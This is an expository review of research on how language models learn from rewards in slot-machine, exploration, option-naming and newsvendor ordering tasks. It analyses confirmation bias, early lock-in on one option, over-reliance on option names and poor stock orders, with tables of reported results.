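When Claude sees only the chosen machine's result, confirmation bias is hard to tell from optimism, because every good result also supports the choice just made. Schubert and colleagues separated the two by also showing Claude what the other machine would have paid. Optimism would lead it to overrate both machines. Claude's choices instead fitted a learning rule that gives good results more weight than bad ones for the chosen machine, and the reverse for the unchosen one.

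The researchers then added visits on which another player made the choice, recorded as "someone else played" instead of "you played". Claude used the extra information, and its regret at the end was .02 a choice, compared with .07 in casinos without the other player. The asymmetry remained for Claude's own choices, with learning rates of .36 and .08, but a single learning rate fitted the other player's results better than two did. The other player also tried both machines equally often, so this result doesn't show that a designer could remove the bias just by attributing past choices to someone else.

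*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a similar attachment outside slot-machine tasks. Language models favoured their own initial answers when they had a chance to change them. The experiments are evidence against the idea that the models did so merely because the answer was in the prompt.

### How this asymmetry can pass for relative value bias

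The one conflict pair in the four-machine task combines a machine that wins 40% of the time, but was the better one in its original pair, with a machine that wins 60% of the time, but was the worse one in its pair. Confirmation bias alone can make a model value the 40% machine more highly. Suppose the model nearly always picks the better machine in each original pair. It then learns at the high rate from the 40% machine's wins, which support its choice, and at the low rate from that machine's losses. For the 60% machine, which it passes over, it learns at the low rate from wins, which contradict its choice, and at the high rate from losses.

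Each expectation settles where the upward and downward adjustments balance. If *p* is the chance of winning, that happens when

*p* · α(win) · (1 − *Q*) = (1 − *p*) · α(loss) · *Q*.

With the average learning rates of .488 and .155, the expectation settles at about .68 for the 40% machine and about .32 for the 60% machine. Equal rates would give .40 and .60, which ranks the machines correctly.

The argument comes from Hayes and colleagues, but putting their average rates into it overstates what happened. The models made 85% of transfer choices correctly in this task. A model that always got the task's one conflict pair wrong could have scored at most five out of six, or 83%, so the models must sometimes have chosen correctly on that pair. Still, this was the only task in which rules without a relative score generally fitted best, so its results don't require a relative score.

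The machines that pay in dollars are different, because each machine's results stay within a few dollars of its mean, and unequal learning rates can shift an expectation only within that spread. With the same average rates, the $18 machine would seem to pay about $18.45 and the $21 machine about $20.55, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. When Hayes and colleagues fitted a rule with two learning rates but no relative score, it reproduced the bias at well below its full size. The bias also appeared in their first study, where the record didn't show which machines the model had picked.

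### How far to trust the fit

Hayes and colleagues compared eight versions of the rule, with or without a relative score, with one or two learning rates, and with one β throughout or a separate one for the transfer test. To check the fitting procedure, they generated artificial choices from each version and tested whether the procedure could identify their source. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When it was wrong, it almost always picked a simpler version that still got the relative score right. The evidence that relative scores matter is therefore stronger than the 66% suggests, while the evidence for the other details is weaker. Fitting the versions to 29 of the 30 runs and predicting the remaining one ranked them in much the same order.

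These checks only compare the eight versions with each other, so they can't rule out a process that isn't among them. At least two such processes can be mistaken for confirmation bias.

One alternative explanation is a habit of repeating choices. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, warn that unequal learning rates can be a statistical artefact if the fitted rule ignores this habit. Someone who has it stays with a machine after a loss, and a rule with no term for repetition can fit this behaviour only with a low learning rate for losses. Neither Hayes and colleagues nor Schubert and colleagues included such a term. Repetition might also explain Schubert and colleagues' other findings. A chooser that repeats its own picks will seem to ignore wins on the other machine, and it has no pick of its own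 to repeat after someone else's turn.

The other is a learning rate that falls over time. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated an ideal statistician choosing between two machines that pay 1 or 0, with full feedback. After *t* results, the statistician's learning rate is 1/(*t* + 3), whether the latest result is good or bad. When Godara fitted fixed learning rates to these choices, the fitted rates showed a confirmation bias. As results accumulate, each new one matters less, so the statistician switches machines less often. A rule with fixed rates can match this by giving less weight to results that contradict the current choice.

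This weakens one of Schubert and colleagues' arguments. They trained small networks only to maximize earnings in their casino tasks. The networks earned more than both Claude and people and showed the same asymmetries, which Schubert and colleagues took as a sign that unequal updating is rational. But they also expected the networks to learn almost ideally, and Godara's result means that an ideal learner can look biased when it isn't. Claude earned less than the networks, so it wasn't learning ideally, and some of its asymmetry may be real. Schubert and colleagues also caution that another process could produce the pattern.

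### Looking inside the network

A rule could predict every choice without being what the network computes. For more direct evidence, Hayes and colleagues examined Gemma 7B, the model trained only to predict text. They ran it through the transfer test 100 times with each kind of record. They recorded the activity of all 3,072 units in its last hidden layer, the final stage before the output, just before it named a machine. They then tested whether each unit's activity varied with the difference in payoff between the two machines on offer, and whether it varied with the difference in relative value, meaning which of them had usually beaten its old partner.

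| Record | Units tracking payoff | Units tracking relative value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19% | 3% |
| With comparisons | 2% | 72% |

Hayes and colleagues set a very strict threshold for counting a unit, so the units they counted are not plausibly due to chance. When the record compared results, information about payoffs was much harder to find in this layer by the time the model chose.

The recordings don't show that this activity caused the choices. With comparisons, Gemma picked the old winner 91% of the time, so a unit that reflected only the coming answer would also have tracked relative value. The analysis did not separate these two explanations. It also covered only the last layer, so the network may have represented the payoffs accurately in an earlier layer but not used them.

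Interfering with the activity is a stronger test. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) did this with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The model had to learn which two moves in a row led to the largest reward. A rule that learned from prediction errors described its choices well, whereas one that only repeated past moves described them worse than chance. Using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into separate features, the researchers found a feature that rose and fell with the prediction error. When they switched it off, the model did worse at the task and its choices looked less like the learning rule's. Switching off the feature in the same layer that was least related to prediction errors did not make the choices look less like the rule's.

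So there is causal evidence for something like the update step, at least in this model and task, but not for ω or the two learning rates. A comparable test of relative value would switch off features that track past wins and check whether the model starts choosing the $21 machine over the $18 one. To test confirmation bias, Schubert and colleagues suggest disabling the units that respond to disappointing results and checking whether the model becomes more optimistic.

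## Repeated choices: settling too early on one option

In the slot-machine tasks, the record listed both machines' results after every round, so a model could keep learning about a machine it never picked. Most real decisions give only partial feedback, so a model that settles early on one option may never get the results that would lead it to switch. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested for this problem in 2024, using models that are now several generations old.

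### Five buttons and 32 prompts

The researchers' main task had five buttons. One gave a point 60% of the time and the other four 40%, and the model had 100 presses. The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, each with two options, which made 32 designs. The prompt could describe buttons or advertisements, hint at the need to explore or stay neutral, and give either a raw list of rounds or a tally and average for each button. It could also ask for one choice or a set of probabilities, and for the answer alone or for reasoning first. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 on most of the designs, but tested GPT-4 on only ten representative ones because it was so expensive to run.

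Only GPT-4 explored adequately, and only when given the hint, the tallies and a repeated reminder to reason first. In a few other setups, the model pressed all the buttons about equally to the end. More often, it stopped pressing the best button altogether. In a longer test of 500 presses with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of its 20 runs.

The table shows some of the 100-press results. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the average for a 40% button and 1 is the average for the best button.

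| Chooser | Runs that never pressed the best button in the second half | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plainest prompt | 50% | .63 |
| GPT-4, with tallies | 60% | .60 |
| GPT-4, with hint | 70% | .45 |
| GPT-4, with hint, tallies and reasoning | 30% | .68 |
| GPT-4, same with repeated reminder to reason | 0% | .47 |
| Greedy rule | 48% | .40 |
| UCB | 2% | .55 |

Each GPT-4 row has only ten runs, so the differences among the first three rows mean little, but there is no sign that tallies help on their own. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call summarising the record essential because of a larger comparison, with 40 runs of 200 presses each. They kept the hint and the reminder and changed only the record. GPT-4 dropped the best button in 12% of runs with the raw list and 3% with tallies. This difference, about five runs against one, could easily be chance.

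There is better evidence for why tallies might have helped these models. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, gave models a finished record for five buttons and asked which had paid best so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the record was long or the averages were close. GPT-5-mini was right every time. Part of the old failure was therefore poor reading of the record, which newer models have overcome, though this test doesn't show whether they explore. (Tallies don't fix everything. In simulated laboratory work, a subject for a later section, Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found that a running summary barely reduced needless re-testing.)

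### How one bad result can end the learning

A chooser can read its record perfectly and still get stuck, like the earlier shop that never went back to free delivery. Suppose option A pays a point 60% of the time and option B 50%. The chooser tries each once and from then on takes the one with the higher average, which is the greedy rule. A happens to fail on its first try and B happens to succeed:

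| Round | Choice | Result | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0 | .50 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0 | .67 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 0 | .50 |

B's average now includes a success, so it can never fall to 0, and A's average stays at 0 because the chooser never tries A again. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) cites this as the classic argument against the greedy rule. The chance of such a start is .4 × .5 = .2. Over 50 rounds, the chooser takes B 49 times and gives up .1 points each time, so its regret is 4.9 points.

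UCB, the rule that adds a margin for uncertainty, would also choose B in rounds 3 and 4. After round 4, A's score is 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 and B's is .67 + .96 = 1.63, so UCB would return to A in round 5. Under full feedback, even the greedy rule would probably recover.

The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because if B starts with a lucky streak, the chooser keeps taking it and soon learns how good it really is. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the resulting bias against options that start badly the hot stove effect. The bias can arise even if the chooser only samples such an option less often. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) gives an example in which results average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A learner looks at two results, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative.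 The learner's final average is −.14 in expectation. A model that also learns more from wins than from losses, as in the previous section, would be even slower to give up a lucky early choice.

Banihashem and colleagues consider a series of choosers who share one record of past outcomes and each act in their own interest. Even if each chooser makes several decisions in a row, and so has its own reason to explore, there is always some chance that the group gives up on the better option for good. A model that gets a fresh prompt every morning to find that day's best offer is in a similar position.

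### Two planets

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (March 2026) tested newer models, including DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Each model played a space explorer who visits planet X or planet Y in search of gold. The researchers ran 200 games of 100 visits for every condition, with four settings for the randomness of the models' word choice. In one version, both planets had a 25% chance of gold. In the other, X had a 75% chance and Y had a 25% chance.

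When the planets had equal odds and the models ran at their least random setting, DeepSeek made at least 80% of its visits to a single planet in 97% of games. This share of games, called the stubbornness rate, was 95% for Gemini and 90% for GPT-4.1. The models almost always went to X first, and early finds there encouraged them to stay. After a visit that found nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time.

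This lock-in didn't reduce the number of finds the models could expect, because when both planets have a 25% chance, every sequence of visits has an expected total of 25. The three models averaged 24.6, 25.4 and 24.7. A player who doesn't know the odds has a reason to try both planets, but nothing it learned could have raised its expected total. The study nevertheless argues that exploration is essential in this version because information is so valuable.

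With unequal odds, a game spent entirely on Y would yield 50 fewer finds than one spent on X. Yet GPT-4.1 averaged 73.15 finds, close to the 75 expected from always choosing X. It chose X 96% of the time, and its four or so visits to Y account for the missing two finds. At the same setting, Gemini averaged 74.2. Making Gemini's word choice much more random cut its total to 50, the same as choosing by coin toss. The study attributes this drop to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2% of visits and could have reduced the total by one or two finds at most. Gemini was also switching planets after a third of its successful visits.

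The good totals are weak evidence of learning, because X was always the better planet and the models started there anyway. A model that always chose X would have earned 75 without learning anything. Y was never the better planet, so the study can't show how often an early preference would keep a model on the worse one.

They also limited each answer to one token (a word or piece of a word), which left no room for reasoning and probably affected the models' choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested models with and without reasoning on a ten-round task with two options and steady payoffs. Reasoning raised the models' deliberate exploration (choosing an option because its payoff is uncertain) to roughly the human level. Reasoning also helped in a 300-round task with four options and drifting payoffs, but the models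 still explored less effectively than people.

The learning rule that the researchers fitted also warrants caution. Its one learning rate was between .09 and .22 with equal odds and between .17 and .33 with unequal odds. It also has a determinism setting, like the β of the previous section, which they capped at 5. Nearly every estimate of this setting was just below the cap. They attribute this to truly rigid choices rather than to the cap, but later concede that a richer rule might be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

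A rough calculation suggests that the limit does matter. With equal odds, the expectation for a planet that the model keeps visiting hovers around .25, if each find counts as 1. The expectation for an unvisited planet stays at its starting value of 0. At a determinism of 5, the probability of choosing the familiar planet is then

1 / (1 + e^(−5 × .25)) = .78.

The rule would therefore switch planets about one time in five, whereas DeepSeek and Gemini switched at most about one time in thirty. Matching them would require a determinism of about 14, or a separate tendency to repeat the last choice, which this rule doesn't include. The fitted learning rates may also be off, because they were fitted with a rule that switches too often.

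*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes models that repeat whichever action appears most often in the prompt, even when its reward is low. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 did not show this habit but still chose greedily.

### Two peers and a misleading average

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026), Choi, Li and colleagues tested how a model decides which peer to trust with a task when several AI agents work together. The model had to pass simple sums to either peer A, which was right 60% of the time, or peer B, which was right 50% of the time. There were 30 runs of 50 rounds each for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

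The prompt provided far more help than the one in the planet game. It listed how often the model had asked each peer, how many answers were correct and the success rate, along with a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. The model could also reason before choosing. Even so, its runs clustered at two extremes, with either nearly every question going to A or almost none. UCB's runs formed a single peak on A's side.

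A two-peaked result like this makes the average misleading. Imagine a chooser that locks onto A in half its runs and onto B in the other half, beside one that tosses a coin every round:

| Chooser | Average correct out of 50 | Expected score in a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Locks onto A or B, half the runs each | 27.5 | 30 or 25 |
| Tosses a coin every round | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Always A | 30 | 30 |

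The first two choosers both average 27.5 correct answers, but half of the first chooser's runs have the best possible expected score, 30, and half have the worst, 25. A user who gets one of the bad runs loses 5 correct answers over 50 rounds and 50 over 500, because a chooser that has stopped trying A can't improve. A single run's score wouldn't reveal this either, since luck alone typically moves it by three or four answers. Detecting it requires counting how often the chooser picked each option.

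In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4's median reward after 100 presses was .63 with the plainest prompt and .47 with the prompt that led it to explore properly. A designer who compared only rewards would choose the plainest prompt, even though GPT-4 had stopped pressing the best button in half of the runs with that prompt. Training can make the problem worse. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models abandoned the best option more often after training on bandit tasks than before, and the distribution of their runs had two peaks.

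Not every run that settled on B reflects poor judgement, however. With success rates of 60% and 50%, even a chooser that split its 50 questions equally would find B ahead about 20% of the time. A test with rates of 60% and 40% is fairer, because an equal split would then put B ahead only about 6% of the time. Qwen still used B for most of the last ten rounds in 50% of runs, so it did no better than if it had picked a peer at random at the start and kept it. (Giving Qwen ready-made UCB scores eliminated these failures, which belongs with the remedies in a later section.)

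Bad luck can't explain all of Qwen's choices. When A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%, Qwen still often gave A nearly all the questions. An unlucky start like the one in the earlier example, but favoring A, would occur in just 5% of runs. The prompt always listed A first, which may have contributed. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but also often settled on one peer.

The prompt's wording may have encouraged all three models to settle on one option. It asked who should get "this question" and didn't mention how many more would follow, so a model had little reason to use a question to learn about the options. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did state the number of rounds, and with similar help GPT-4 explored well. Their task also had a larger gap between the options, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

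### When one failure becomes a rule

Many agents also write themselves notes after a task, and a note about one unlucky result can keep affecting later choices. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on 11 current models and 256 simulated tasks. Each task offered two tools, with a log of at least 180 past runs for each tool. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, the better tool failed by chance, and the model wrote a lesson from the failure. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the latest failure and the lesson, and picked a tool for the next run.

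The model picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The tools' success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points, so the model would lose at least 1.7 successes per 100 such choices. Nakayashiki designed the tasks so that one more failure could never change which tool looked better in the log.

The effect was about 18 percentage points when nothing in the log indicated whether failures were independent, and about 4 when the log included a statement that they were. In the first case, avoiding a tool that has just failed may be reasonable, since it could still be broken. The effect stayed below 10 points in five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but reached 35 in another. The experiment stops after one choice, so it doesn't show whether an agent would keep avoiding the better tool.

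In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in text games with unfamiliar rules. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. After a single combination failed, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 added a rule to its own prompt against trying many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Agents also kept repeating strategies that partly worked instead of looking for better ones. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the full record of past games beat every method that turned experience into lessons or rules, but with Opus 5, two of those methods reached higher scores than the full record.

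## Fields and clothes: when an option's name outweighs its results

Bad luck can make a chooser give up on the best option, but a language model may also avoid that option from the start because of its name. Most of the tasks so far named their options after letters, colours or made-up planets, which are unrelated to payoffs. Real options have names like "free delivery" or "heavy parka", and a model has already learned a lot about such things from its training text.

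In August 2026, Austin and colleagues tested how options' names affect models' choices. Three models each made ten choices among three options that paid 75, 50 and 25 points. The prompt gave the number of turns, how often the model had picked each option, and each option's average payoff. Depending on the setting, the options were arms in an openly described bandit task, fields for a farmer to plant, or clothes to recommend to a website visitor, with notes on the visitor's preferences and climate. In the main version, each option always paid the same amount, so one try was enough to learn its value, although the prompt described the payoffs as random.

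### Four kinds of name

The names were random strings, words of praise or blame, ranks, or descriptions that a reader could judge from general knowledge. The table gives examples of the helpful assignment, in which the best option has the best-sounding name.

| Kind of name | Pays 75 | Pays 50 | Pays 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | f4tjo5 | 88pdak | 4y11s9 |
| Sentiment | Phenomenal | Typical | Repulsive |
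| Rank | Highest Reward | Intermediate Reward | Lowest Reward |
| Real-world, farm | Productive Grassland | Rocky Hills | Arid Desert |
| Real-world, clothes for the cold | flannel long-sleeve shirt | midweight t-shirt | tank top |

For the misleading assignment, the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst options. The control names were random strings, which have no misleading version.

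Regret is again the points lost as a fraction of the worst possible loss, here 500 points over ten turns. Trying each option once and then staying with the best loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 points, a regret of 0.15. The upper-confidence-bound rule, which does not use names, scored 0.15 in all three settings. The next table lists each model's regret with helpful names first and misleading names second. The bandit task had no real-world names.

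| Setting | Names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit task | Ranks | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.13 / 0.27 |
| | Sentiment | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| | Random strings | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Farm | Ranks | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.15 / 0.17 |
| | Real-world | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| | Sentiment | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
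| | Random strings | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Clothes | Ranks | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| | Real-world | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| | Sentiment | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| | Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

When the options had helpful names, Qwen and OLMo often beat the upper-confidence-bound rule because they chose the best option immediately. In the bandit task, Qwen picked "Highest Reward" on every turn of every run. When the names were reversed, the same reliance on them made results much worse.

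The names clearly caused Qwen's loss, since it tried all three options and did about as well as the rule when random strings replaced them. OLMo tended to settle on an option early whatever the names were. With random strings as field names, it tried only 1.4 fields on average and scored 0.47, close to the 0.50 average for picking a field at random and staying with it. For OLMo, the names mainly determined which field it stuck with.

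The rank names are a harsh test. The name "Highest Reward" almost states the option's payoff, so a model that trusts the name is reading the prompt literally. The field and clothing names are a fairer test because they only suggest what the options might pay.

Gemini was much more robust. It usually tried every option and stayed with the best one, and its only large loss was 0.56 for clothes with misleading real-world names. But Gemini had no limit on its reasoning, while Qwen and OLMo were limited to 150 tokens, so some of its advantage may come from being allowed to reason for longer.

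Each figure is an average of only ten runs, and one very bad run can raise it by almost 0.1. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the large ones persisted when the researchers added noise to the payoffs. Gemini's 0.56, for example, became 0.51 with a little noise and 0.53 with more. With five ranked options instead of three, Gemini's regret for misleading names in the bandit task rose from 0.27 to 0.60. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since trying five evenly spaced options once each would produce a regret of 0.25.

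None of the three models was among the strongest available, and stronger ones may rely less on names. In an early sign of this, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels on the examples in a prompt and found that only the larger models followed the examples rather than the labels' ordinary meaning. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters never followed the reversed labels.

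### Two runs with the wrong clothes

OLMo's regret of 1.00 means it made the worst possible choice on all ten turns of all ten runs. On the first turn, it picked the item called "Highest Reward" and earned 25 points. The prompt then showed an average of 25 for that item and no results for the other two, so OLMo could not tell whether 25 was a good payoff. But the payoff was positive, and the item's name suggested a high one. OLMo picked the same item on every remaining turn and finished with 250 points. If it had switched to "Lowest Reward" on the second turn and stayed with it, it would have finished with 700.

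Gemini made a subtler mistake in a run that Austin and colleagues describe in detail. The visitor lived in a cold climate and wanted a shirt. The tank top paid 75, the midweight t-shirt 50 and the flannel shirt 25. After six choices, Gemini had picked the t-shirt four times, the flannel shirt twice and the tank top never. The run continued as follows:

| Choice | Pick | Payoff | Gemini's written reasoning |
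|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | T-shirt | 50 | It has paid best so far; a tank top is the worst choice for the cold and not worth exploring |
| 8th | Flannel | 25 | It suits the climate and has only two results, so it may be better than it looks |
| 9th | T-shirt | 50 | It has reliably paid more than flannel; a tank top is very unlikely to pay well |

Gemini did explore, but when the evidence was inconclusive, it favored only the shirt with the suitable name. Two results are little evidence for rejecting the flannel shirt, and the tank top had no results. Over these nine choices, Gemini lost 300 of a possible 450 points.

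In both runs, the missing result did the damage. Names have less influence when the prompt already contains the facts about every option. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial models to recommend one of ten skincare products, nine of them from invented brands. When the listed facts were identical, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. In head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand with clearly better facts won about 97% of the time, and a rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star was usually enough. (Claude Sonnet was harder to persuade and switched only 22% of the time at the smallest rating advantage.)

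Models show a similar preference when choosing between hotels of equal price and measured quality. In *PriceBench* (2026), 11 of 23 models preferred all five hotel chains to an otherwise identical independent hotel, though the number fell to seven after the researchers accounted for neighbourhood. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that the same web page ranked lower in AI search under an invented brand than under its real one. A model choosing for a shopper can read an unfamiliar brand's rating, but in a bandit task it has to pick an unfamiliar option to learn its reward.

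### Negative payoffs and warnings

Austin and colleagues also ran the task with payoffs of −25, −50 and −75. These are the original payoffs minus 100, so the best option and the gaps between options stayed the same, but the models explored much more.

They also tried two additions to the prompt, using the original payoffs. One was a warning that names may mislead and need not match the rewards, and the other was the same warning plus "Make sure to explore". The table shows regret in the clothing task, again with helpful names first and misleading names second.

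| Model and names | Ordinary prompt | Negative payoffs | Warning | Warning and "explore" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ranks | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Qwen, real-world | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.15 / 0.46 | 0.06 / 0.79 | 0.16 / 0.50 |
| OLMo, ranks | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 0.38 | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.16 / 0.25 |
| OLMo, real-world | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.12 / 0.38 | 0.09 / 0.91 | 0.12 / 0.41 |
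| Gemini, ranks | 0.15 / 0.22 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.23 |
| Gemini, real-world | 0.07 / 0.56 | 0.12 / 0.27 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.16 / 0.25 |

Austin and colleagues think the models compare a payoff with a scale learned from their training text, where positive rewards usually mean success. To test this, they forced the models to choose the option with the favoured name first and set its payoff between −2 and 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch on the next turn if the payoff was below zero. Gemini did this only for clothes with real-world names. The payoff's distance from zero had no clear effect.

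A chooser that expects 0 from any untried option would behave in much the same way, rating the familiar option above the others after earning 25 from it and below them after losing 25. People show a milder version of this pattern. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2016) analysed the repeated choices of 198 people and found that 63% switched options more often when facing losses than when facing gains, while 35% did the opposite.

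This suggests subtracting a constant from every payoff before adding it to the record, which would leave the ranking of the options unchanged. Austin and colleagues don't offer this as a remedy, and it can make results worse. With helpful ranks, Qwen lost almost nothing on the original payoffs but 0.14 on the negative ones, because it then tried the worse clothes too.

The warning alone was unreliable. It cut Gemini's worst result from 0.56 to 0.18 but hardly helped Qwen or OLMo when the clothes had real-world names. In the farm task, the warning raised Qwen's regret with misleading real-world names from 0.28 to 0.45, though with ten runs this may be chance.

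Adding the instruction to explore worked much better for Qwen and OLMo. With ranks, it brought their regret to between 0.16 and 0.25 whether the names were right or wrong, close to the regret from trying every option once. With real-world clothing names, their regret was still 0.50 and 0.41. Gemini did slightly worse with the instruction than with the warning alone, probably because it kept exploring after it had found the best item. The researchers never tested the instruction without the warning, so its separate effect is unknown.

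All these results come from prompts that gave a tally and average for each option. When Qwen got a raw list of past turns instead, its regret with misleading real-world field names rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

### When the names are right

A farmer has good reason to plant the productive grassland before the arid desert, and Austin and colleagues accept that such expectations are often desirable. These expectations may even be the reason to use a language model instead of a statistical rule. Meaningful names can also make learning easier. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) found that models could still learn from rewards when numbered labels replaced meaningful ones, but the task was harder.

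The case for using names is strongest when there are too many options to try. Harris and Slivkins used ratings of 1,682 films and allowed only 1,000 recommendations per user, too few to try each film once. They had a language model use its prior knowledge to pick ten promising films, then used UCB1 to learn which of the ten the user liked. UCB1 earned about 672 points with Qwen-2.5's selection and 735 with Mistral-7B's, compared with 570 for ten films picked at random.

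With just three options, names must be highly reliable for trusting them to help. Suppose the real-world clothing names are sometimes right and otherwise exactly reversed. Based on the regrets under the ordinary prompt, the names would have to be right about 84% of the time for Gemini to match the upper-confidence-bound rule, about 87% for Qwen and about 90% for OLMo. These thresholds are somewhat high, because names that are only slightly wrong would do less harm than reversed ones.

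The task also lasts only ten turns, which favours trusting the names. Trying all three options once loses 75 points however long the task lasts. Over 100 turns, that is only 1.5% of the largest possible loss, so a model that always followed the names would need them to be right 98.5% of the time to do as well.

A statistical rule can start from a language model's predictions and still correct them. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) describes a live system that does this for newly posted comments. *Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurate the predictions need to be. The researchers had GPT-4o predict which of two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines various Americans would choose. They trained a relative of UCB on 10,000 of these predictions, then let it learn from real survey answers.

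The guesses lowered regret by 11.5% compared with starting from nothing. When the researchers reversed 30% of them, regret was still 7.5% lower, and at 40% it was 3% lower. With half of them reversed, regret was 7.8% higher than when starting from nothing, and with 70% reversed it was 32% higher. Even unaltered guesses can raise regret slightly, as Qwen 3's did for holiday destinations.

The rule performed far better with wrong expectations than Qwen did when choosing clothes by itself, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. When the ranks were misleading, Qwen's regret was 0.90, compared with 0.16 for random strings, and it tried an average of only 1.3 of the three items.

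## Ordering stock after seeing past demand

When a shop decides how many shirts to stock, its options are numbers, without names that could distract a model from the results. Some ordering decisions also have a correct answer that the shop can work out before it sees any results. The standard example is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller buys newspapers without knowing how many people will want one, and unsold copies are worthless the next day. Fashion retailers face much the same decision when they order a season's clothes in advance.

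### The best order and the cost of missing it

Suppose a unit sells for 12 and costs 3. Adding one more unit to an order always costs 3, but it brings in 12 only if demand is high enough to sell it. If F(*q*) is the chance that demand is no more than *q*, the extra unit is worth buying as long as 12 × (1 − F(*q*)) is greater than 3. The best order, *q\**, is the point where the two are equal. For any price *p* and unit cost *c*,

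*p* × (1 − F(*q\**)) = *c*, which gives F(*q\**) = (*p* − *c*) / *p*.

Here the fraction is 9/12, so the seller should order enough to meet all demand three times out of four. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, the best order is 225 units. At a unit cost of 9, the fraction drops to 25% and the best order drops to 75 units.

An order of *q* sells *q* − *q*²/600 units on average, so the expected profit at a cost of 3 is 9*q* − *q*²/50. That comes to 1,012.5 for an order of 225, 1,000 for 200 and 900 for 150. Ordering 25 too few therefore loses about 1% of the profit, and ordering 75 too few loses about 11%. At either cost, the loss is

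(*q* − *q\**)² / 50,

so profit hardly changes near the best order but falls faster and faster further away. The same error hurts more when margins are thin. At a cost of 9, the best possible profit is only 112.5, and an order of 150 loses all of it.

### Orders that barely respond to cost

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, all of them now old. The models ordered an imaginary product that sold for 12 francs and cost either 3 or 9. Demand ranged from 1 to 300, and the prompt told the model whether it was evenly spread, bell-shaped or skewed. The models ordered for 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated each condition ten times with different demand figures. The models had to find the best order themselves in the first experiment, while the prompt included the formula for it in the second.

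The wodgets come from *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000), in which 34 business students placed orders at both costs. The table compares the students' average orders with those of the models in the first experiment, for evenly spread demand. The expected profits are calculated from the formula above.

| Chooser | Order at cost 3 | Expected profit | Order at cost 9 | Expected profit |
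|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 225 | 1,013 | 75 | 113 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 976 | 175 | −89 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 965 | 169 | −64 |
| Llama (8B) | 148 | 893 | 158 | −27 |
| Business students | 177 | 966 | 134 | 43 |

At the low cost, GPT-4's error would reduce profit by less than 4%. At the high cost, all three models would lose money on average, while the students would still make a profit.

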